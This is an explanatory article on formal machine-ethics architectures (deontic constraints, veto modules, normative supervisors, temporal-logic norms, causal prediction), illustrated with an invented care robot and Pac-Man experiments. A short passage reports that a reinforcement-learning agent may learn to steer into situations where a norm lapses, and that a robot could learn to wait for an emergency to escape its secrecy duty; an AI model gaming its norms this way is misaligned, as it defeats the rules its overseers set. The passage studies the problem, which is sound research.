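# Formal architectures for machine ethics: constraints, causal reasoning and vetoes

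## The parts of the architecture and the terms needed

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make machines behave in ethically acceptable ways. One family of designs divides a machine's decisions among separate components so that people can inspect and correct the ethical part on its own. Such a machine's behavior depends on four things. Its internal state is whatever it stores between decisions, such as beliefs, memory, goals and commitments. Its constraints are the conditions an action must meet to count as ethically acceptable. Its causal model consists of variables and rules for how each variable depends on others. The machine uses this model to work out what an action would change. Its veto module, also called a governor, guard or shield, can stop an action before it happens. A further component, the proposer, pursues the task and suggests what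 to do. It may be a conventional planner or a trained neural network.

The first systems of this kind were robots with hand-written rules. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) traces the earliest implementation to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, whose "ethical governor" checked an autonomous weapon's proposed strikes against the laws of war. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) points out that the designer must choose such rules beforehand, so the machine copes badly with situations the designer did not foresee. Learning from examples avoids that problem but brings others. Delphi, a neural model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments, predicted such judgments accurately but showed systematic biases, according to *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues,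 2026). GRACE, the design proposed in that paper, belongs to a newer group that leaves the learned model in place and wraps explicit rules and reasoning around it. Early prototypes exist for a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards, and for a large language model. According to *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026), most current work instead tries to change a model's values from within, by further training or by steering its internal activity, or gives the model a written constitution by which to regulate itself.

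### A care robot and a missed dose

An invented case illustrates the parts. A robot looks after a patient at home, and one of its jobs is to make sure the patient takes a prescribed medicine. The patient has missed a dose and has asked the robot not to tell anyone. The robot has five options.

| Action | Task value | Probability of serious harm | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0.30 | none |
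| Remind the patient | 3 | 0.18 | none |
| Call the daughter | 4 | 0.06 | breaks confidence |
| Notify the nurse | 4 | 0.06 | breaks confidence |
| Hide the medicine in food | 6 | 0.02 | deceives |

All the figures are invented. Task value measures how far an action advances the robot's job, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. The probability is the chance that the patient is seriously harmed if the robot takes that action. The proposer uses the task values, the causal model supplies the probabilities, and the constraints determine the entries under "rule broken". The two actions that break no rule also carry the highest risk, and calling the daughter has the same entries as notifying the nurse.

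The case is close to systems that researchers have built. Dennis and Fisher describe a decision component that chose among six actions, including recharging, reminding a patient to take medication and notifying an overseer. It ran on a simulator of the small humanoid robot Nao.

### How one decision passes through the parts

At each time step *t* the robot receives an observation oₜ, for instance an untouched pill box and a spoken request. It combines this with its previous state to get a new one:

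bₜ = u(bₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Jahn and colleagues use this update rule for agents of almost any kind. In a language model, bₜ may hold the conversation so far. In a robot, it may hold a map of the rooms and the robot's progress on a task. In the care robot, it now holds the missed dose and the patient's request. The request matters because the ethical standing of an action depends on the state. If the patient had asked for nothing, calling the daughter might not break a confidence.

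The causal model M then takes the state and each available action *a* and returns the predicted effects:

eₜ(a) = M(bₜ, a)

These effects are usually probabilities, because the robot knows only part of the situation. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, show how to handle that. They start from a function that gives the probability of reaching an outcome ω when the agent takes action *a* in a fully described situation ω′. They then average over all the situations that fit what the agent knows, weighting each by how likely it is:

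P(ω | b, a) = Σ P(ω′ | b) · P(ω | ω′, a), summed over every ω′ compatible with b

The 0.18 beside "remind" would be an average of this kind, taken over the situations that fit the robot's knowledge. In some of them the patient takes the medicine after a reminder, and in others the patient refuses and either comes to no harm or falls seriously ill.

Next the constraints sort the actions. If A is the set of available actions and C the set of constraints, the permitted set is

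Permₜ = { a in A : a meets every constraint in C, given bₜ and eₜ(a) }

A constraint may apply to the action itself (for example, a ban on deceiving the patient) or to its predicted effects (for example, a limit on the probability of serious harm). The permitted set may contain several actions, exactly one, or none.

The proposer now suggests the action that best serves the task, and the veto module checks the suggestion:

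pₜ = π(bₜ, Permₜ)

aₜ = pₜ if pₜ is in Permₜ, and otherwise aₜ = fₜ

Here π is the proposer's method for choosing actions, aₜ is the action the robot actually takes, and fₜ is the fallback action, such as stopping, replanning or asking a person.

Jahn and colleagues include the final check, even though the proposer has already received the permitted set, because the proposer in an advanced agent is often partly a neural network. Firm guarantees about such a network's output are hard or impossible to obtain, and a separate module that tests each proposal against explicit conditions is easier to reason about. In other designs, such as Arkin's governor, the task system makes its proposal before any ethical check, so only the veto can stop an impermissible action.

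This scheme is a composite, and published models each leave out some part of it. The equations for GRACE contain the state update, the permitted set, the proposal and the guard, but no separate term for predicted effects. Baum and colleagues include prediction and compute the permitted set with what they call a deontic filter, but they have no veto afterwards. Their agent filters its options, keeps those with the highest expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by probability), and picks at random if several remain. The random pick is a tie-breaker, a rule for choosing among actions that the ethical specification ranks equally. If the filter removes every option, their procedure yields no action. They note that a system which must never stop operating needs principles that always leave at least one option.

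Baum and colleagues argue against the simpler design, in which the machine maximises a single score that combines ethics and task. Their example is a hospital robot whose battery is running down. A patient in front of it needs resuscitation, and the robot has enough power to help, but not enough to reach its charging station afterwards. If further emergencies are likely enough, leaving to recharge has the higher expected utility. Assigning more value to a saved life does not change this, because it also raises the value of the later rescues. Baum and colleagues think the robot ought to stay, and that even people who disagree should not build one that leaves, since nobody who saw it leave the patient would trust it.

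A consequentialist, who judges actions by their outcomes alone, can answer that lost trust should be counted among the outcomes. Baum and colleagues concede that this might be enough for a machine that is a full moral agent. They reply that no current machine is one, that consequentialism is not common sense, and that the public wants certain actions ruled out in advance. I think the last point is the strongest, because it holds whichever moral theory is correct.

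Jahn and colleagues add engineering reasons for separating ethics from the task. When a single learned policy mixes the two, outsiders cannot see why a decision was made, and the people it affects have no stated rule to contest. The policy's implicit rules tend to fail in unfamiliar conditions, and testers have to examine the whole policy at once. These are design arguments that measurements do not yet support. The first item on their list of planned evaluations is how much separation reduces task performance and increases computing.

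### Obligation, prohibition and permission

The vocabulary for constraints comes from deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the traditional scheme, which takes obligation as basic and defines the other terms from it. With O for "it is obligatory that" and ¬ for "not":

- *p* is forbidden when O¬p holds, that is, when there is an obligation that *p* not happen.
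- *p* is permitted when O¬p does not hold.
- *p* is optional when neither Op nor O¬p holds.

Every action is then obligatory, optional or forbidden, and an action is permitted if it is obligatory or optional. If the care robot is obliged not to disclose the missed dose, calling the daughter about it is forbidden. If the robot is obliged neither to remind the patient nor to refrain from doing so, reminding is optional.

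This division holds only if obligations never conflict, meaning Op and O¬p are never both true. A machine's rules can easily violate that assumption. Suppose a hospital gave the care robot a further rule, to report every missed dose to the nurse. Notifying the nurse would be obligatory under the reporting rule and forbidden under the confidentiality rule. Every other action would violate the reporting rule, so the permitted set would be empty. Sileno and Zurek call an empty set of acceptable actions an unresolved normative conflict, and point out that doing nothing is also a decision.

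Obligation also differs from necessity, because whatever is necessarily true is true, but agents can violate their obligations. Proving that an action is forbidden therefore does not by itself prevent a robot from taking it. The architecture also needs a mechanism, such as a veto, that makes the robot act on the conclusion.

Sileno and Zurek put the three terms into a form that a program can use by treating each directive as a function that takes a state and an action and returns "forbidden", "permitted" or "obligatory". The function is partial, meaning that it may return nothing for some combinations, so the designer has to choose a default for those. Under a permissive default, every action that no directive forbids is acceptable, while under a restrictive default, only actions that a directive expressly permits or requires are acceptable. The restrictive default departs from the traditional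 scheme, in which "not forbidden" and "permitted" mean the same. For example, if no directive mentions reminders, a care robot may remind the patient under the permissive default but not under the restrictive one. Under the restrictive default, the robot is not allowed to wait either, unless a directive permits or requires it.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

A machine can follow a rule without representing it. The philosopher James Moor built a classification around this point in his 2009 essay *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. Ethical impact agents are machines whose operation has good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount or an aircraft alarm that warns pilots when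 the ground is near. Explicit ethical agents process ethical information about a situation and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Full ethical agents can do this too, and they have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. Moor recommended explicit agents as the target for research because full agents might never exist.

A care robot that cannot contact anyone would keep the patient's confidence implicitly. A robot that can make calls and checks each proposed call against a stored rule about confidences would be explicit in Moor's sense.

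Moor's classification is popular but loose. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020) objects that it does not separate machines by their technology and that Moor never defines a moral agent. *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) objects that applying it requires examining the machine's internal reasoning, which is often too complex and opaque. The paper proposes a test that an outside observer can apply. An agent meets an expectation implicitly if it is unable to violate that expectation. An agent is explicitly ethical if some theory of which actions are ethical predicts its behaviour better than any known rival, and nobody can guarantee that it will always act as the theory prescribes. For example, a robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and a staircase is an implicit agent if its maker can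 prove that it will never push the child down the stairs. It is an explicit agent if it weighs consequences and generally avoids such accidents, with no guarantee. Under the paper's formal definitions, no machine can be both in the same situation.

The two criteria classify the same machine differently. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues give an unmanned vehicle with Arkin's governor as an example of an implicit agent, while Dennis and Fisher include the governor in a survey restricted to explicit agents. *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, by Dennis and Slavkovik, also lists it among explicit systems, although Marija Slavkovik co-wrote the paper with Dyrkolbotn in the same year. The disagreement is mostly about terminology. A machine with stored constraints and a veto module is explicit by Moor's criterion because it reasons with ethical rules. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues call a machine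 implicit if it is unable to break such rules, and the machine comes closer to this as its veto becomes more reliable.

Their criterion has a legal purpose. If a machine breaks a rule that its maker guaranteed it could not break, the machine is defective, and ordinary product liability applies. If the maker relied on the machine's judgment, they argue, the law needs a standard closer to the due care it requires of people.

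Dennis and Slavkovik consider implicit agents clearly preferable where they are feasible, because engineers can evaluate the moral choices while building the agent. Explicit reasoning is for settings too unpredictable or complex for that, plausibly including a patient's home. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) points out that explicit agents, unlike full moral agents, do not decide their own criteria of right and wrong, so the developer or deployer has to ensure that their reasoning is ethical and needs some way to verify it.

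## Writing the ethical constraints

A machine can check a moral requirement only after someone has turned it into a condition on things the machine can observe or compute. The simplest condition gives a verdict on one action in one state, as the directives of Sileno and Zurek do. Together the directives fix an acceptable region, AR, and the agent takes the action with the highest value inside it:

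a*(s) = the action a that maximises v(s, a), among those with (s, a) in AR

For any one state, the actions in this region form the permitted set. The value function v may measure progress on the task or something of moral worth, such as the patient's comfort. In both cases it ranks only permitted actions, so a forbidden action stays forbidden however high its value. In this scheme, an agent without directives is a pure consequentialist, while an agent with directives and a value function that is zero everywhere is a pure rule-follower and may take any permitted action.

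### How the default changes behaviour

Directives rarely cover every case, and the designer's choice between the permissive and the restrictive default decides the cases they leave out. Suppose the care robot has three directives, which forbid breaking a confidence, forbid deceiving the patient, and permit waiting. None of them covers reminders.

| Default | Permitted set | Action with highest task value | Probability of serious harm |
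|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | wait, remind | remind | 0.18 |
| Restrictive | wait | wait | 0.30 |

The restrictive default leads to the riskier action here, even though it sounds more careful, because it forbids any action the rule writers overlooked. The permissive default allows such actions, so if an engineer later gives the robot control of the front door, the robot is allowed to lock the patient in until someone writes a rule against it. The restrictive default therefore suits machines that always have a harmless action available, but waiting is not harmless for this patient.

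Neither default on its own makes the robot carry out a duty. If a fourth directive obliges the robot to remind the patient, waiting still lies in the region under both defaults, and a robot that assigned more value to waiting would wait. To prevent this, the designer has to add an axiom that an obligation to do one thing forbids the alternatives. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) deliberately omits such an axiom. It treats norms as guard rails rather than motives, reduces obligations to permissions, and has each plan check the relevant norms before proceeding. Such norms can stop a robot from deceiving a patient but will never prompt it to give a reminder.

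Hard constraints can also exclude very good actions, so Sileno and Zurek accept that someone must keep reviewing them. To handle conflicts between directives, they add a function that uses the values at stake in the current state to return overriding rules for that state. One option is to override a norm only when doing so prevents more than a set amount of harm. The designer must then specify which alternative the harm is compared with. Notifying the nurse lowers the care robot's risk figure by 0.24 compared with waiting, but by only 0.12 compared with a reminder. With a threshold of 0.20, the robot would override confidentiality on the first comparison but not on the second.

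### Duties that arise after a violation

A rulebook also has to cover what happens once the machine has broken a rule. Logicians call a duty that comes into force through the violation of another duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. Here is one for the care robot:

1. The robot must not tell anyone about the missed dose.
2. If it tells someone, it must tell only the nurse.
3. It tells someone.

Most people would conclude that the robot should tell only the nurse. Standard deontic logic, the usual formal system for obligation, produces a contradiction instead. In that system, whenever *p* logically entails *q*, an obligation to bring about *p* entails an obligation to bring about *q*. Let *t* stand for "the robot tells someone" and *n* for "the robot tells only the nurse". Then:

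- O¬t, from sentence 1
- t → On, from sentence 2
- t, from sentence 3
- On, from the previous two lines
- Ot, because telling only the nurse entails telling someone

The robot now has a duty to tell someone and a duty to tell no one, but the logic does not allow both. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasons this way could derive any duty.

Writing sentence 2 as O(t → n) removes the contradiction, but the robot can then no longer derive On from the fact that it has told someone, which was the purpose of the sentence. Worse, O¬t already entails O(t → n), and equally entails that if the robot tells someone it must tell the whole street.

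The example copies the structure of Forrester's paradox, in which Smith must not murder Jones but, if he does, must murder him gently. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) cite the paradox as a classic example of a contrary-to-duty obligation. They also argue that linear temporal logic, in which engineers often write safety rules, cannot handle such obligations properly. The logic describes which sequences of events are acceptable, but it has no operator for what ought to happen as distinct from what does happen, so it cannot make one duty depend on the violation of another.

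### Rules that stronger rules defeat

Neufeld and colleagues use defeasible deontic logic. A strict rule in this logic always yields its conclusion. A defeasible rule yields its conclusion unless a stronger rule gets in the way, and a defeater only blocks other rules without establishing a duty of its own. A separate list records which rules are stronger than which. For the care robot, such a rulebook might contain:

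- r₁: the patient asked for secrecy ⇒ the robot must not tell
- r₂: there is an emergency ⇒ the robot must tell (r₂ is stronger than r₁)
- r₃: the patient has consented ⇝ the robot may tell (a defeater)

To prove that the robot must not tell, a program must find a rule with that conclusion whose conditions hold, then show that every rule for the opposite conclusion either does not apply or is beaten by a stronger rule that does. In an emergency, r₂ overrides r₁. If the patient has consented, r₃ blocks r₁ and explicitly permits the robot to tell. Neufeld and colleagues distinguish this from weak permission, which exists only because no rule forbids an act. If r₁ were strict, consent would change nothing. If r₁ and r₂ were unranked, an emergency would leave the robot with neither duty, and it would follow its default.

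The logic handles duties after a violation better because its conclusions come only from written rules. An obligation to tell only the nurse does not create an obligation to do everything that telling the nurse entails. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with an operator ⊗ to express such duties. "Must not tell ⊗ tell only the nurse" means that the duty not to tell applies initially, and the duty to tell only the nurse takes effect if the facts show a breach of the first.

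### The normative supervisor

Neufeld and colleagues tested the logic on an agent that plays the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze eating food pellets while two ghosts, one blue and one orange, wander at random. After eating a power pellet, he can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The ethical rule is that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. A program called a normative supervisor sits between the part of the agent that reads the game's state and the learned policy that chooses moves. It removes the forbidden moves, and the policy picks the best of the rest.

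The agent can only stop or move north, south, east or west, and none of these actions is called "eating a ghost". The supervisor therefore needs what philosophers of law call a constitutive norm, a rule that one thing counts as another in a given context. For example, moving north counts as eating a frightened ghost if the ghost is within reach of the cell to the north. This rule is cautious, since the ghost may move away. More abstract duties also need constitutive norms. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) gives Pac-Man a duty of benevolence and makes it checkable with the rule that eating a person is not benevolent. The program can then detect this breach of benevolence but no others.

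The agent trained on 250 games and then played 1,000 test games under each rulebook. The following results are for a policy that had learned to hunt ghosts:

| Rulebook | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| No eating ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Same, and no entering power-pellet cells | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Same, and no entering the areas around them | 0% | −175 | 0 |

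The basic ban barely reduced the agent's wins, and its score fell by about as much as one would expect without the ghost bonuses. The remaining breaches happened when Pac-Man had no compliant move. Neufeld and colleagues prove that this can occur only when Pac-Man is between two frightened ghosts in a passage or in a dead end with one ghost at the exit.

When a supervisor filters a policy that has never learned about the rules, stricter rulebooks can lead to failure. The forbidden areas in the last row contain food that Pac-Man must eat to win, so defeat was certain. In the third row winning remained possible, but the policy kept recommending the forbidden cell. The supervisor removed that move each time, and Pac-Man sometimes stood still until a ghost caught it.

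When every move breaks a rule, the supervisor chooses the move with the highest score, calculated as the number of rules the move would satisfy minus the number it would defeat. Neufeld and colleagues used this method to test a duty that applies after a violation, which requires Pac-Man to stand still if he does eat a ghost. In a recorded position, moving east, moving west and stopping all broke the ban on eating ghosts. With the new rule added, east and west each broke two rules and stopping broke one, so the supervisor recommended stopping. Standard deontic logic cannot reach this conclusion, though the test covered only one position.

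The score counts all rules equally, so one grave breach scores better than two trivial ones. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) instead gives each norm a weight and minimises the total weight of the violations. This handles a duty that applies only after another is violated, whatever positive weights are used, because breaking both duties always adds more weight than breaking only the first. For norms that interact in other ways, someone has to choose weights that reflect the right priorities. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) applies a similar idea to the Pac-Man rules, using constraints that a solver may break for a penalty.

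A permission that depends on a violation risks encouraging that violation. In one variant, Pac-Man could eat ghosts freely for the rest of the game once it had eaten the first. It committed 55 violations in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra rewards taught the agent to get into positions where a violation was unavoidable. The evidence for this is thin, because the agent under the plain ban ate 43 ghosts, each a violation, and the difference between 43 and 55 could easily be chance. Even so, the permission does give the agent an incentive to seek out such positions. Alcaraz (2026) studies this incentive as "norm avoidance" in the thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, using test settings in which the agent itself can bring about the condition that defeats a norm. Similarly, a care robot whose duty of secrecy lapses in an emergency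 could learn to wait for an emergency.

### Authorisation before a dangerous action

Some requirements concern the order of events. Suppose the care robot can also give a strong sedative, but only after the nurse has authorised the dose. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, give a pattern in temporal logic that fits this case, which they call a maintenance obligation:

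□(β → (δ R α))

The box means "at every step", and R means "releases". Whenever the trigger β occurs, α must hold until δ has happened, and forever if δ never happens. Here β is "a new dose falls due", α is "the robot does not give the sedative" and δ is "the nurse authorises it".

Small changes to such a formula can change what it requires. The condition α must still hold at the step when the authorisation arrives, so the robot can act from the next step on. The trigger β must also be a momentary event. A lasting condition, such as "the patient is in pain", would renew the ban at every step, including the step at which the robot gives the drug, so the formula would forbid the drug altogether. If "no sedative until authorised" were written with the more familiar operator "until", it would also require the authorisation to arrive eventually. A robot whose nurse never answers would then violate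 the constraint through no act of its own.

For a duty with a deadline, such as reporting a fall before the end of the shift, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan use □(β → (α R ¬δ)). Here β is the fall, α is the report and δ is the end of the shift. The formula means that after a fall, the shift may not end until the report has been made.

A program checks these formulas by translating each into an automaton, a small machine with a fixed set of conditions and rules for moving between them. The automaton for the sedative has three conditions: clear, barred and violated. A new dose moves it from clear to barred, and an authorisation moves it back. Giving the drug while the automaton is barred moves it to violated. The agent adds the automaton's current condition to its internal state, so it can apply a rule about history by checking only its present state.

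*Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2020) proposes checks that run while the agent operates. They can require that a condition hold eventually, always or never between two points in time. A check can start only after certain events have occurred, and it can include a repair to carry out if the requirement fails. Costantini's rules also take context and role into account. For example, a police officer may arrest a suspected criminal, while an ordinary citizen may call the police. In a video game, almost any action is acceptable unless small children are watching.

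An earlier technique, the restraining bolt, turns a temporal rule into a reward that a learning agent receives for satisfying a formula. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan point out that a conditional rule also counts as satisfied whenever its condition is absent, so the agent is rewarded for doing nothing relevant. In their example, a merchant gathers resources, sells them at a market and must not cut down trees. The merchant leaves the tree alone only if the reward per step exceeds 103.1, but finishes the journey only if it is below 60.0, so no single reward achieves both. If the reward is too high, the merchant lingers in a bandit-infested area to collect more of it. The researchers propose penalising violations and giving no reward for compliance.

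### Constraints on a whole policy

A constraint applied to each action separately can allow risk to build up. Suppose a directive caps the probability of serious harm at 0.20 per action. It allows a reminder, which has a probability of 0.18. If the patient misses two doses and the robot responds to each with a reminder, the chance of serious harm is 1 − 0.82², or about 0.33, assuming the two risks are independent. To limit the total risk, the constraint must apply to the policy, the rule that assigns an action to every state.

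Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, work with constraints of this kind. The planner looks for the policy π with the highest task value V among those that satisfy a moral principle ρ:

maximise V^π subject to ρ(π)

They call the loss of task value the price of morality, and define it as the largest gap in that value, over all states, between the best policy without the principle and the best policy with it. In the care robot's single decision, the best action without the principle is to hide the medicine, which has task value 6. Under the permissive default the robot reminds the patient instead, with task value 3, so the price is 3. Under the restrictive default in the earlier example it waits, and the price is 6. The measure covers only task value, so it leaves out the rise in the probability of serious harm from 0.02 to 0.18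 in one case and to 0.30 in the other.

Nashed and colleagues tested three principles on a simulated car at a point where two lanes merge into one. The car has the right of way and can continue or let another car in. Each principle has a tolerance that sets how strictly it applies:

- Act utilitarianism requires an action whose total expected value for the other vehicles lies within the tolerance of the best available total. The car always gave way at tolerances below 1.80, sometimes gave way between 1.80 and 3.80, and never did above that.
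- The Golden Rule, as they formalise it, forbids lowering any other vehicle's expected value by more than the tolerance. The car sometimes gave way below 0.48 and never above it.
- The veil of ignorance requires the car to fare about as well as any other vehicle in the same situation, ignoring facts such as which lane each is in. Below a tolerance of 1.50 to 1.78, depending on the facts ignored, no policy met the requirement. Above it the car never gave way.

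A designer can thus adopt a demanding principle and undo it with a generous tolerance, since all three principles then produce the same selfish policy. Nashed and colleagues add that it remains hard to predict which policy a principle will produce. They also consider it useful to learn that no policy is acceptable. In a version of the test with a higher accident risk, the Golden Rule allowed no policy when the tolerance was below 0.50, which gives engineers a reason to ask whether an autonomous system should be used there.

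Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combine the policy-wide view with temporal rules and probabilities. One of their constraints requires a robot to avoid a hazard until it reaches its goal, with probability at least 0.85. Their algorithm starts from a policy that meets the constraint, then goes through the states one by one. In each state, it calculates how likely each available action is to lead to compliance, discards those below the threshold, and switches to the most valuable remaining action if that improves on the current choice. It stops when no switch helps. The algorithm applies the threshold in nearly every state, which is stricter than the original problem, where only the starting state has to meet it.

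Makarova and Abbas prove that the result satisfies the constraint and that no single permitted switch would improve it. A better policy may still exist, but reaching it would take several changes at once. The algorithm found the best policy in a test with four states, but it got stuck on an inferior policy in a larger test, a grid with obstacles. Adding random choices helped only partly. At the best setting, 42 of 100 runs reached the best policy under the constraint about hazards. The method also assumes that the norms do not conflict.

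### Legal rules in a robot's planner

Waldner and colleagues combined several of these forms in a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a nine-cell grid. The law forbids entry to the center cell. When a sign turns yellow, the robot must take the cube to a check-in cell. If the cube has not trespassed, the sign then turns green and a stronger rule permits entry to the center. The sign's color records the authorisation, so the rules need no temporal operators. The robot responded to the color, entering the center on 7.4% of the decisions where the law forbade it and 53.5% of those where the law permitted it.

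The experiment compared three ways of treating the law over 400 runs each. One robot ignored it. Another discarded every step it predicted would break the law. A third added a penalty for each predicted violation, but could still take a shortcut that was worth the penalty.

| Treatment of the law | Reached the goal | Whole cube stayed out of the center | Cube's midpoint stayed out of the center |
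|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 99.8% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Violating steps discarded | 66.2% | 65.5% | 94.8% |
| Violations penalised | 95.8% | 44.8% | 55.7% |

Treating the law as a hard constraint gave much better compliance than penalizing violations, but the robot completed considerably fewer tasks. Much of the remaining non-compliance came from errors in the robot's predictions of where the cube would end up. With perfect information about the cube's position, compliance rose to 93%.

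The last two columns show scores for the same runs under different readings of one short rule. "Keep out of the center cell" may refer to the whole cube or to its midpoint, and it may apply throughout a push or only when the cube is at rest. For the robot that discarded violating steps, compliance ranges from 65.5% under the strictest reading to 97.8% under the most lenient. A legislator would probably not think of these questions, and an engineer would answer them without realizing that they are legal questions. Waldner and colleagues suggest publishing each rule together with the measurement its drafters intended.

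They also changed the law in the middle of a run, requiring the cube to return to its starting cell. When the law changed, the cube was in the center in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 112 of those the change revoked a valid permission it had held. A duty to leave the forbidden cell after a violation brought the cube out by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. In the main experiment, the same duty took effect 129 times for the law-abiding robot, 68 of them wrongly, because the cube was not in the center.

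### Written and learned constraints

People wrote the rules by hand in all these systems, but a machine can also learn them from examples of good conduct or from judged cases. The Pac-Man work allows a rough comparison, because Noothigattu and colleagues had earlier trained an agent to avoid eating ghosts in the same maze. That agent ate 0.03 ghosts per game over 100 games, with an average score of 1,269. The supervised agents ate 0.02 or 0.04, depending on the policy, and scored about 1,210. On this one simple rule, the two approaches performed about equally well.

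Written and learned constraints differ more when someone wants to change or inspect the rule. An engineer can edit the supervisor's rulebook without retraining the policy, and can see which rule blocked a move. Changing a learned constraint means retraining the agent and then testing whether the new behaviour is right. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan add that it is hard to collect enough demonstrations and to be sure that they show ethical behaviour. The weakness of written rules is that whoever writes them must think of the exceptions. The supervisor's log helps by recording each forced violation, which shows where the rulebook needs another rule.

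Other researchers use machine learning to produce rules that people can read. Alcaraz builds a pipeline in which several advisors, each representing a stakeholder such as the user or manufacturer, argue over whether a norm applies in the current situation. Writing down every reason for and against a norm would take too long, so an algorithm extracts the reasons from data. Costantini describes earlier work on chatbots that starts from general ethical guidelines and learns more specific rules from annotated cases. That work uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples.

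GenEth, a program by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, applies the same technique to ethical dilemmas. Ethicists supply cases and say which of two actions is preferable. The program describes each action by how far it satisfies or violates certain duties, such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy. It then searches for a principle, based on the differences between the actions, that reproduces the ethicists' verdicts.

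Such a program can extract a rule that fits the ethicists' verdicts, but more than one rule may fit them. Suppose a patient refuses a mild painkiller. Compared with staying silent, notifying the nurse scores 1 point better on preventing harm and 1 point worse on autonomy, and the ethicists prefer silence. Another patient refuses a heart drug. Notifying now scores 3 points better on preventing harm and again 1 point worse on autonomy, and the ethicists prefer to notify. Both "notify if the harm difference is at least 2" and "notify if it is at least 3" fit these verdicts, so the answer for a patient with a difference of exactly 2 depends on which rule the program selects. Because the rule is written out, a reviewer can spot the gap and ask the ethicists for a verdict on that case.

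## Predicting what each action would cause

To check an action against a limit on harm, the care robot needs the probability that the patient will come to serious harm if it takes that action. Estimating this from how often patients came to harm after the same action in past records can be badly misleading, because carers' choices depend on the patient's condition. For example, they tend to call for help when a patient already looks ill.

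### Ten thousand missed doses

Suppose a care service has records of 10,000 patients who missed a dose. Of these, 8,000 had a mild form of the illness and 2,000 had a severe form. Carers notified a nurse about some of these patients.

| Illness | Nurse notified | Came to harm | Nurse not notified | Came to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 200 | 2 (1%) | 7,800 | 1,560 (20%) |
| Severe | 1,800 | 468 (26%) | 200 | 140 (70%) |
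| All | 2,000 | 470 (23.5%) | 8,000 | 1,700 (21.25%) |

In the bottom row, patients did slightly worse when carers notified a nurse. A veto module that blocks any action with a higher probability of serious harm than waiting would block the notification if it took its probabilities from that row. Yet notification was associated with far less harm among both mild and severe patients.

The bottom row compares different kinds of patient. Severe cases made up 90% of the patients whose nurse knew and only 2.5% of the rest, and each overall rate is an average weighted by those shares:

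- with notification: 0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 26% = 23.5%
- without notification: 0.975 × 20% + 0.025 × 70% = 21.25%

The robot is deciding about one patient, whose illness does not become more severe because the robot makes a call. Both averages therefore need the same weights, namely the shares of mild and severe cases among all 10,000 patients:

- notify: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 26% = 6%
- wait: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 30%

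These are the probabilities of 0.06 and 0.30 in the care robot's list of options. With them, notifying the nurse easily passes the constraint on harm (another constraint covers confidentiality). If the harm constraint were a fixed limit of 22%, a module using the raw rates would veto the notification and let the robot wait, and one using the adjusted rates would do the opposite.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives the example of early Covid-19 figures, in which Italy had a higher fatality rate than China overall but a lower rate in every age group.

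### Observation and intervention

The raw rate is the probability of harm given an observed notification, while the adjusted rate is the probability of harm given an intervention, which means setting a variable by acting on it.

A structural causal model, which expresses each dependence between variables as an equation, makes the difference precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill:

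- gas level = gas connected × knob setting
- flame = gas level × igniter
- cooking = flame × meat on grill

With everything connected and the knob at 3, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. Suppose someone overrides the usual mechanism and sets the flame to 1, perhaps by burning kerosene in the grill. To represent this, one replaces the equation for the flame with "flame = 1". The other equations stay the same, so the meat comes out rare and the gas level is still 3. By contrast, someone who only observed a low flame could reasonably conclude that the gas was low.

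In the patient records, severity influences notification, and both influence harm. When the robot itself decides to notify, the equation that linked notification to severity no longer applies. The variable is simply set to "yes", and severity keeps whatever value it had. Writing do(*a*) for an intervention that carries out action *a*, and *s* for severity, the adjusted rate is:

P(harm | do(a)) = Σ P(harm | a, s) · P(s), summed over mild and severe

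The raw rate uses P(s | a) instead of P(s), so the action counts as evidence about the patient. The averaging formula that Baum and colleagues use avoids this mistake because it weights each possible situation by P(ω′ | b), which does not depend on the action. If the robot knows that its patient is severely ill, it can compare 26% with 70% without averaging.

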